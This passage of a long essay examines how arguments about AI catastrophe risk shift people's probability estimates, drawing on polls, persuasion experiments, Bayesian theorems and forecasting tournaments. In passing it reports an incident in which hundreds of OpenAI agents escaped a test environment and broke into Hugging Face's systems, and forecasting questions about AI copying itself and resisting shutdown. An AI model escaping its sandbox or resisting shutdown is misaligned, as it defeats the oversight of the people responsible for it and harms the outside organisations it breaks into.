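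One of the eleven texts was a control, which AI Impacts introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Eight of the ten real arguments did better at raising estimates. Yet respondents rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, though every argument's average rating was between 2 and 3. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. These ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether an argument gives anyone a reason to worry.

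The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to build catastrophic tools, or change happening too fast. The "second species" argument and the one about competent non-aligned agents raised estimates less. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, so the exact order may be due to chance.

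The argument from expert opinion came last, although campaigners often rely on it in public. A reader of the post noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of the substantial probability experts assign to extinction, while respondents' own estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone at 24% who trusts the experts should become less worried on hearing this figure, and someone at 0.1% should become more worried. The argument's average effect therefore depends on how many respondents started above 5% and how many below.

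### Counterarguments and answer boxes

In the first AI Impacts poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If the direction of each change had been random, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about one time in eighty. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth polls, and estimates then rose overall. But these were separate polls, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people within a single poll to see the counterarguments or not.

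Assuming the effect is real, it is unclear which version is the better test. People who read only the argument may overestimate it, while people who also read the counterarguments heard the skeptical side last, with no reply. The same reader suggested following each counterargument with a response. That might cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection, but it might also reverse the direction again. The Harvard event included objections too, but Soares could answer them, and estimates went up.

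The way people entered their answers also affected the results. AI Impacts gave respondents a text box, a slider or a set of buttons showing ranges. People with sliders changed their estimates far more often in both directions, presumably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People with buttons started with much lower estimates. Two of the buttons were for under 1% and 1% to 5%, which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. The answer format could therefore make an audience look more skeptical or more changeable even when the argument was the same.

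### Readings for AI experts

Field tried something similar with AI experts. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a reading that took less than five minutes. Field assigned one of four texts at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals;
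- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, which is mostly about technologies other than AI;
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a *Wired* article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Experts found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. On average, they were slightly more concerned after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no significant difference between the texts, which included an alarming scenario and an ordinary news article.

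Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews that a short text can't shift. That may be right, but only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part of the survey, which leaves about 22 per text. With groups this small, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. The study therefore can't show which argument moved which kind of expert, and it is weak evidence that the arguments are equally persuasive.

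Previous exposure doesn't fully explain the result either. Most of Field's experts had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence. In this they resembled the Harvard newcomers more than the Harvard experts, but their views hardly changed. They may have had professional reasons for doubt that newcomers lack. Some objected to the evidence, and one complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph". They also read alone for a few minutes, whereas the Harvard audience spent an hour in a room with the speaker.

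In March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the risk. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred texts written for them by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This fits the good reception of Russell's excerpt. But although Field's experts preferred that excerpt, it didn't persuade them significantly more than the other texts did, so a text's popularity with an audience doesn't show that it changes their views. Experts' tastes may also have changed a good deal since 2022.

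### Tests with control groups

Larger studies have measured the effect of messages about AI risk more reliably, though most used headlines or slogans rather than full arguments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, on AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

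Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe throughout.

Because the experiments used random assignment and a control group, the headlines very probably caused the rise. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect was about 6% of the five-point scale and 3% of the ten-point scale. Neither figure converts into a Bayes factor. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that their original question may have mixed up the likelihood of a catastrophe with its severity,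 and a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. In one part of the study, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles warning of catastrophic and other large-scale harms, and passed a comprehension test on them. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to the catastrophe claim.

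Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324 for the change in views of AI's effect on society. Like the Harvard ratio, this is evidence that the group's average answer changed, and a large enough study could produce an enormous factor for a tiny change. They compared this group's answers before and after, without a control group. To avoid repetition, they also used different questions about loss of control and safety testing the second time, so the wording could explain some of the change on those topics.

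In the main part of their study, Hou and colleagues did compare groups. They gave 718 people neutral texts about language models or recommendation systems, some of which described AI in human terms. Describing AI this way made little or no difference to people's views. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's content may matter more than its style, at least over a single session.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that tested which messages about AI might lead people to act. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen, and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall,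 though respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of six.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all are persuasive. It also doesn't measure changes in belief. A respondent could become much more worried about extinction after reading one message and still choose a message about jobs as a better reason to sign a petition. The ranking is an uncertain guide even to action, because people in the foundation's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics.

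Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of existential risk partly to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, and suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message. The survey did not test this explanation. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strong version of it, since five headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings.

The order in which people hear messages may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. The consultancy recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, and raising future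 catastrophes last. It reports that this order works for men and women of both ideologies. Focus groups are not representative samples, but the result is compatible with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, because a message that does badly alone could do better after others have made it seem less remote.

### Do opposed groups move together?

Political scientists have studied many more persuasive messages than AI researchers have, and some think audiences differ less than people assume. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that persuasive information moves people of all kinds in the same direction and by about the same amount. The effects are small, typically around 5 percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. The AI studies described here measured views immediately, so their effects may have faded in the same way.

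In one of Coppock's experiments, some participants read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax, and others read nothing. Everyone then rated the policy from 1 to 7. Coppock and his co-authors ran the experiment with about 1,000 people recruited online and again with policy professionals in Washington. Among the professionals who had not read the article, Republicans rated the flat tax about 2.5 points higher than Democrats did. But the article raised both parties' ratings by between half a point and one point, and the online sample responded similarly. Coppock's *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016) draws the same general conclusion from 20 survey experiments.

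A study of online debates by Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie seems to conflict with the idea that everyone responds to arguments in much the same way. It found that people's prior beliefs predict a debate's outcome better than the debaters' language does.

The two findings mostly concern different things, and Coppock's flat-tax experiment shows how both can be true. Prior beliefs can largely determine where people end up while having little influence on how far an argument moves them. Among policy professionals, the parties were about 2.5 points apart in how favorably they viewed the flat tax after the experiment, while reading the article shifted views by a point at most. Party was therefore a much better predictor of a professional's final view than whether they had read the article, even though the article had a similar effect on both parties.

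The results would conflict if prior beliefs also predicted how much people changed their minds, or in which direction. This may happen in debates, where people see arguments from both sides and can tell which debater shares their outlook. Coppock calls this kind of influence a group cue and sets it aside to study only the effect of information. *Endorsements vs. Information* (2025), a later paper by Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, compares the two in messages about COVID-19 and reports evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion. Arguments about AI risk often combine group cues with information, for instance when a speaker lists the famous scientists who are worried.

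In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), other political scientists question how widely parallel persuasion applies. John Sides doubts that many real political messages come without group cues. Diana Mutz points out that if groups always move by the same amount, they will never agree. She also notes that information "may not be novel to some", in which case it should not affect everyone equally.

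Mutz's point about novelty may reconcile Coppock's work with the Harvard results. Coppock mostly compares groups defined by party, age, race or education, and there is no strong reason to think one party has heard a given argument and the other hasn't. At Harvard, academics and non-academics also moved by similar amounts. Clear differences appeared only when Kestin and Soares divided the audience by familiarity with the topic. Groups with opposed opinions might therefore move in parallel only when an argument is equally new to both.

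### What an equal shift means at 5% and at 50%

Two audiences can raise their probability estimates by the same number of percentage points without finding an argument equally strong, because the evidence needed for a given rise depends on where they started. Suppose a talk moves a skeptical audience from 5% to 10% and an undecided audience from 50% to 55%. The skeptics' odds go from 1:19 to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of about 2.1. The undecided audience's odds go from 1:1 to 11:9, a factor of about 1.2. Measured in bits, the skeptics responded as if they had received more than three times as much evidence.

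Where people start matters less for many political questions, since moving from 40% to 45% and moving from 60% to 65% both take a Bayes factor of about 1.2. It matters more for AI catastrophe because many people start below 5%. Nobody can calculate a Bayes factor for Coppock's tax experiment, because support for a policy is not a probability. Andrew Little raises this problem ("how can we do Bayes' rule on an attitude?") in the conversation with Coppock's critics.

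Very different individual responses can produce the same average change in probability. If a talk raises the average estimate of 100 people by 5 percentage points, all of them may have risen by 5, or ten may have risen by 50 while the rest stayed the same. It is also possible that thirty rose by 30, twenty fell by 20 and the other fifty didn't change. A campaigner might be happy with any of these results, but someone judging the argument would want to know why twenty people lowered their estimates after hearing it.

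The average also depends on the makeup of the audience. Kestin and Soares' figure for the whole audience, a rise of about 6 points, combines +12 for people who knew a little, +10 for those with moderate knowledge, +3 for those who knew a great deal and −4 for experts. If those group averages held elsewhere, the same talk by Soares would have raised the average by 11 points in an audience split evenly between people with a little and moderate knowledge, and lowered it by about 2 in an audience with three experts for every person who knew a great deal.

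## Whether debate and shared evidence remove the effect of priors

None of the audiences in the previous section spent much more than an hour with an argument, and priors may matter most at that early stage. If people kept sharing evidence and answering one another's objections, their opinions might converge wherever they started. We could then call an argument strong if it persuaded people in the long run, without specifying the audience. Two well-known theorems seem to support this possibility, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tested it by paying people who disagree about AI to argue with one another for weeks.

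### Evidence that outweighs the prior

Good's die was either fair or loaded so that it landed on 6 a third of the time. Suppose one gambler thinks there is a 1% chance that it is loaded and another thinks there is a 90% chance. They watch 100 rolls together and see 33 sixes. Each 6 multiplies both gamblers' odds that the die is loaded by 2, and every other roll multiplies them by 4/5, so the 100 rolls have a Bayes factor of about 2,800. The first gambler ends at 96.5% and the second above 99.99%, which narrows the gap between them from 89 percentage points to less than 4.

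They are still nearly 10 bits apart, however, because every roll moved both of them by the same number of bits. They agree only because there was enough evidence to push them both close to certainty.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Suppose two people apply Bayes' theorem to the same endless stream of observations, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Each should then be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will eventually become almost identical. The condition is strict because it covers claims about the whole stream. If one gambler is sure that a die lands on 6 exactly a sixth of the time in the long run, and another is sure that it does so a fifth of the time, each gives zero probability to what the other believes. They will never agree, even though neither has ruled out any finite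 series of rolls.

The theorem applies poorly to the catastrophe claim. A catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so nobody can count how often it occurs over a long series of cases. People can observe related things, such as accidents and safety tests, but the theorem guarantees only that their predictions about future accidents and tests will converge. It also sets no limit on how long agreement takes. If the claim has a deadline of 2100, people in 2101 will agree about whether it was true, but two people could remain far apart until then, so the theorem doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision now.

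*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) makes the related complaint that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI do not come from any validated model or method. It does not object to forecasting in general. Forecasters of elections or inflation will soon have a poor record if their priors are badly wrong, but a badly wrong prior for extinction may never be corrected that way.

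### Agreeing to disagree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved another theorem, which doesn't require a long stream of evidence. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational Bayesians with identical priors must have identical posteriors if their posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

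Suppose two researchers share a prior of 15% and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence. The first piece has a Bayes factor of 3 and the second has a Bayes factor of 1/3, so the researchers move to 35% and 5.6%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two factors cancel, so both return to 15% without either having described their evidence.

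Now suppose two other researchers also announce 35% and 5.6%, but these are just their priors. The announcements reveal no evidence, so neither researcher has a reason to change their estimate, and they can disagree forever. Aumann's theorem can't show that debate removes the effect of priors, because it assumes that the priors are the same from the start. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls this assumption problematic and adds that it is hard to make people's honest estimates common knowledge.

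The theorem can still help explain why people disagree. If two people share all their evidence, believe each other to be honest and rational, and continue to disagree widely, then they had different priors, in the broad sense that includes their views about what the evidence means.

### One warning heard in two ways

Suppose the head of a leading AI laboratory warns in public that AI could kill everyone, and two listeners both put the probability of catastrophe at 15% before hearing the warning. The first thinks the speaker is candid, and would expect such a warning with a probability of 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.3 if not. The Bayes factor is about 2.7, which raises this listener's estimate to 32%.

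The second listener thinks such warnings are publicity, reasoning that a company close to disaster would avoid attracting regulators, while one with a less capable product would gain from making it sound powerful. This listener gives the warning a probability of 0.4 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if not. The Bayes factor is 0.67, and the listener's probability of catastrophe falls to 10.5%.

The two listeners agreed before the warning and are now more than 20 percentage points apart, though both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. They would also have diverged without a warning, with the first falling to about 5% and the second rising to 21%.

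Readers can take a real warning as a bid for attention or as a reluctant admission. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discusses this message and observes that people often make predictions to get attention, and that the "AI merchants" have certainly got it. A reader who shares his suspicion will give Hubinger's estimate less weight than one who takes it as a reluctant admission.

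Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp examined such cases in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). A fact can't move two people in opposite directions if it depends only on whether the claim is true, and they agree on how probable the fact is if the claim is true and if it is false. But it can if the fact also depends on something else they disagree about, which in the example is the speaker's candor. The two listeners could accept all four probabilities and differ only in how likely they think the speaker is to be candid.

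Let *c* be that probability, and suppose candor has nothing to do with whether a catastrophe is coming. Averaging over the two readings gives

Bayes factor = (0.8*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*)) / (0.3*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*))

This is greater than 1 when *c* is above 2/7, so anyone who thinks the speaker has more than about a 29% chance of being candid should become more worried, and anyone below that threshold should become less worried.

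The warning also changes how far people trust the speaker. Two listeners might both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker is candid, while one puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and the other at 90%. After the warning, the skeptical listener lowers the chance of candor to 40%, because the warning sounds like something a publicist would say. The worried listener raises it to 64%. If the speaker later warns of another danger, the two listeners will no longer agree on how seriously to take it.

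In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that people who are unsure how signals relate to the truth can go on disagreeing even after seeing infinitely many of them. For instance, after thousands of tests everyone might accept that AI systems resist shutdown 30% of the time. One listener thinks this rate is four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, while another thinks it is a quarter as probable, because dangerous systems would hide their resistance. If both started with a 15% probability of catastrophe, they end at 41% and 4%. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still holds, since both listeners expect resistance in 30% of future tests.

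### The persuasion tournament

Whether real people converge is a separate question from whether ideal reasoners must. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments as well as for making forecasts.

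The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing evidence, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that nobody would soon prove them wrong.

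There is some evidence that bias contributed to the disagreement. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. These overestimates also mean that the participants lacked common knowledge of one another's opinions, which is one of Aumann's conditions for agreement. But even perfect Bayesians could have finished far apart if they had different priors or interpreted the same facts differently, so the lack of convergence does not by itself show bias.

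Some commentators blamed the tournament, complaining that discussion had declined over time, that few participants knew machine learning well, and that many had little previous exposure to the arguments for AI risk. The institute designed a smaller and more intensive project to address these complaints.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. In the tournament, the eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the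 project, recommended many of them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was narrowly defined as either human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to under a million people or a tiny world economy.

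Skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Participants then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they tried to summarise each other's views and think of cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of the calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

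The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. How much the gap narrowed depends on the scale used to measure it.

| | Start | End | Change in percentage points | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 | +0.26 |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | −5 | −0.42 |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | −5.0 (20% smaller) | |
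| Gap in bits | 8.4 | 7.7 | | −0.68 (8% smaller) |

The disagreement shrank by a fifth in percentage points, with almost all of the movement coming from the concerned group. Measured in log-odds, it shrank by only about a twelfth, and the skeptics accounted for nearly two-fifths of the movement. Closing the remaining gap of 7.7 bits would take a Bayes factor of about 208, equivalent to nearly five independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 3 each.

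The log-odds figure is the better measure of how the two sides responded to evidence, because evidence with the same Bayes factor for everyone leaves the gap in bits unchanged. News that multiplied everyone's odds by 3/4 would move one person from 25% to 20% and another from 0.10% to 0.075%. The gap in percentage points would shrink by a fifth, even though the two people would be just as far apart in log-odds.

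### Why so little of the movement was persuasion

News from outside the project seems to have changed some participants' estimates. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the reaction to AI risk among policymakers and the public as a reason. They could have read about that reaction without talking to skeptics.

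Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a topic that may have come up in the discussions. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, and the third gave no reason. So at most three of the six changed their estimates because of an argument from the other side, and perhaps only one did.

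The change in the skeptics' estimates is even harder to attribute to argument. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The gap between the two groups' means shrank by 16% when measured in percentage points, but by only about 2% in log-odds. With eleven people in each group, one person's change of mind can noticeably alter any of these figures. A comparison group that followed the same news without taking part in the debate would have helped separate its effect from that of events.

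One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary counted the result against the concerned side, writing that if a long argument fails to move intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The reader would have felt differently if the superforecasters' estimates had risen to 1% or 2%. That would have required a Bayes factor between 10 and 20, whereas the rise in the median skeptic's estimate corresponds to a factor of 1.2.

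This is a fair challenge, because the skeptics' estimates barely moved even on the scale that makes small changes look larger. But the skeptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament, and had heard many of the arguments before they gave their 0.10% estimate. Like the Harvard experts, they may have had little left to learn from hearing the same case again.

In other fields, too, collaborations between opponents seldom fully convert either side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the researchers surveyed described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One respondent rejected the question, writing that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!" That view is easier to hold in a field where the collaborators can run an experiment that would settle their dispute.

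### Measuring a crux

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that could be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four more detailed ones. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The institute then calculated their estimates of how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

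Rosenberg and colleagues compared the cruxes using two measures. One, the value of information, is how much one person should expect to learn about the catastrophe claim from the answer to a question. In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if this happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

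Their figures for Alice match a standard formula from information theory, in which a person with credence *p* has an uncertainty of

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. (The bits used so far measured a change in odds.) At 20%, Alice's uncertainty is 0.722 bits. After she learns the answer to the question, it will be 0.855 bits if she goes to 28% or 0.627 if she goes to 15.7%. Weighted by the 35% and 65% chances she gives these outcomes, the average is 0.707. She should expect to lose 0.015 bits, or about 2% of her uncertainty. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. By the project's standards, 2% is a high score. The best question for the median concerned participant scored 5.3%, and the best for the median skeptic scored 9.5%.

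Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question without coming closer to agreement. The value of discrimination therefore measures how much the answer should reduce their disagreement. It is positive for a "convergent" crux and negative for a "divergent" one, which should increase their disagreement. Whether the laboratory head will issue a warning is a divergent crux for the two listeners above, because they agree at first and will disagree whether or not the warning is issued.

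In an invented case of an almost perfect convergent crux, Alice thinks extinction is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an enormous acceleration of economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that acceleration will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob 44%, so they will agree about extinction once they know whether it has happened.

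The real participants were not like Alice and Bob. The table shows the medians for some of the questions.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of event: concerned / skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned / skeptics | Risk if it doesn't: concerned / skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
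| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| AI causes two deadly disasters, the second worse than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.4% / 0.10% |
| AI transforms economic growth by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 19.8% / 0.10% |

Each median may come from a different participant, so the rows need not be consistent with each other. But they show that the groups disagreed about the growth question and would still have disagreed after learning the answer, with medians of 26% and 0.5%.

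The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can do things like replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If the answer were yes, the skeptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance.

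Arithmetic partly explains why the expected change is small. The average of a person's possible future credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is, must equal their present credence. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of learning something that would move them to 1% or higher. So the measures show how much each person expects to move, given their own prior, and that expectation can be wrong. If the concerned group's 25% for the METR question is right, the skeptics' expected final credence is about 0.33%, more than three times their starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study such "counterpart credences", meaning how far one side will move if the other is right about how likely the crux is.

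Skeptics would have learned most from other superforecasters changing their minds, while the opinions of respected safety researchers mattered far more to the concerned group. If each side waits for its own experts to change their minds first, neither will learn much from the other.

Skeptics would have become more worried if AI caused two deadly accidents of increasing size, while the concerned group would have become less worried, perhaps because they thought early disasters would force governments to act. But when participants answered a quicker version of the question, the concerned group's median went up instead, to 37%, so people's views on what an event would mean may not be very stable.

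Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. Learning whether AI will raise American economic growth above 4% a year, or whether governments will require safety tests, would not have changed the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. Debates about AI often concentrate on such topics, and participants may not notice that their estimates don't depend on them.

### Four explanations for the gap

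Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement:

- the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments;
- they expected different things to happen by 2030;
- they expected different things to happen in the longer term;
- they had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

They found moderate evidence that the two sides did not simply misunderstand each other. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's main arguments in terms close to the ones its opponents used. One reader noticed an exception: the concerned group's own list began with the point that survival would require many things to go right, but the skeptics' version of that list left it out. The omission is important because this point directly answers the skeptics' leading argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

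Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much either, since no single crux accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. But the institute did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, so a combination of cruxes might explain more.

The evidence was better for a difference in long-term expectations, consistent with what Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the concerned group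 gave a probability of 40% and the skeptics 30%, a gap of only 0.6 bits in log-odds.

Much of the original gap therefore came from the date and the definition. But when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, still a gap of 5.5 bits.

The last explanation is the closest to a difference in priors. Skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Skeptics also put less trust in multi-step theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behavior in practice.

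Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while those who expect continuity can cite the historical record. The institute has proposed testing the same people on an unrelated dispute, which would help to decide between these explanations.

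### Later forecasts and the incidents of 2026

If short-term events showed that one group was the better judge, the other might have a reason to defer to it. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

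Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because experts had been more optimistic about some climate technologies. More importantly, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. So far, then, a forecaster's good record is little help in deciding whether to trust their estimate of extinction risk. The check is also weak evidence about the 22 people in the 2023 project as a group, since only the skeptics are known to have come from the tournament.

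Superforecasters no longer predict slower progress in AI's abilities than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters' median date for AI systems that succeed 80% of the time at software tasks taking a human expert eight hours was 2028, and experts' was 2030. Tests of AI's abilities provide a steady stream of results that everyone can see, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem requires.

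Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe are also closer than they were in 2022. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article gives overall medians from the institute's survey of May and June 2026. Experts put the chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 2.4%. In the 2022 tournament, the figures for AI catastrophe were 12% and 2.13%. The gap in log-odds has shrunk by more than half, almost entirely because the experts' figure is lower. But the panels were separate, so the difference may be due to who took part and not to anyone changing their mind.

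That survey closed on June 10, about a month before AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, so it can't show how either group reacted. Harford reports later figures from a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters. The project uses AI systems as forecasters, and they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford gives no earlier figures for these systems, so we can't tell whether the incidents changed their estimates.

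According to Insider.gr, later reports on the incidents by OpenAI and METR described both gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures and how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. A skeptic could give most weight to the careless procedures, which a company can fix, while a worried reader could focus on the coordination.

The same difficulty affects the Forecasting Research Institute's leading crux, which is due to be resolved in 2030. The institute will decide whether any finding meets the crux's terms, but a reader of its LessWrong post was already confused about them because one version of the criteria seemed much harder to satisfy than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention a suggestion by Alex Lawsen, who commented on their report, that participants may have pictured different events when forecasting. If asked to suppose that an AI system resists being shut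 down, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless fault that only technically counts as resistance.

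## Success with an ideal audience

In the adversarial collaboration, skeptical and concerned participants spent eight weeks trying to persuade people who had already made up their minds. A lawyer has an easier job, needing to convince only the jury and not the opposing lawyer. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has proposed judging philosophical arguments in a similar way, by their effect on an imaginary jury that is perfectly rational and has no opinion yet. An argument's success would still depend on an audience, but the audience would be the same for everyone.

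### A jury of agnostics

Van Inwagen set out his criterion in *The Problem of Evil* (2006), a book about whether the suffering in the world disproves the existence of God. By this criterion, an argument for a claim succeeds if someone could use it, under ideal circumstances and in the presence of an ideal opponent, to convince an audience of ideal agnostics that the claim is true. In *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, Hu (2017) defends this criterion against its critics.

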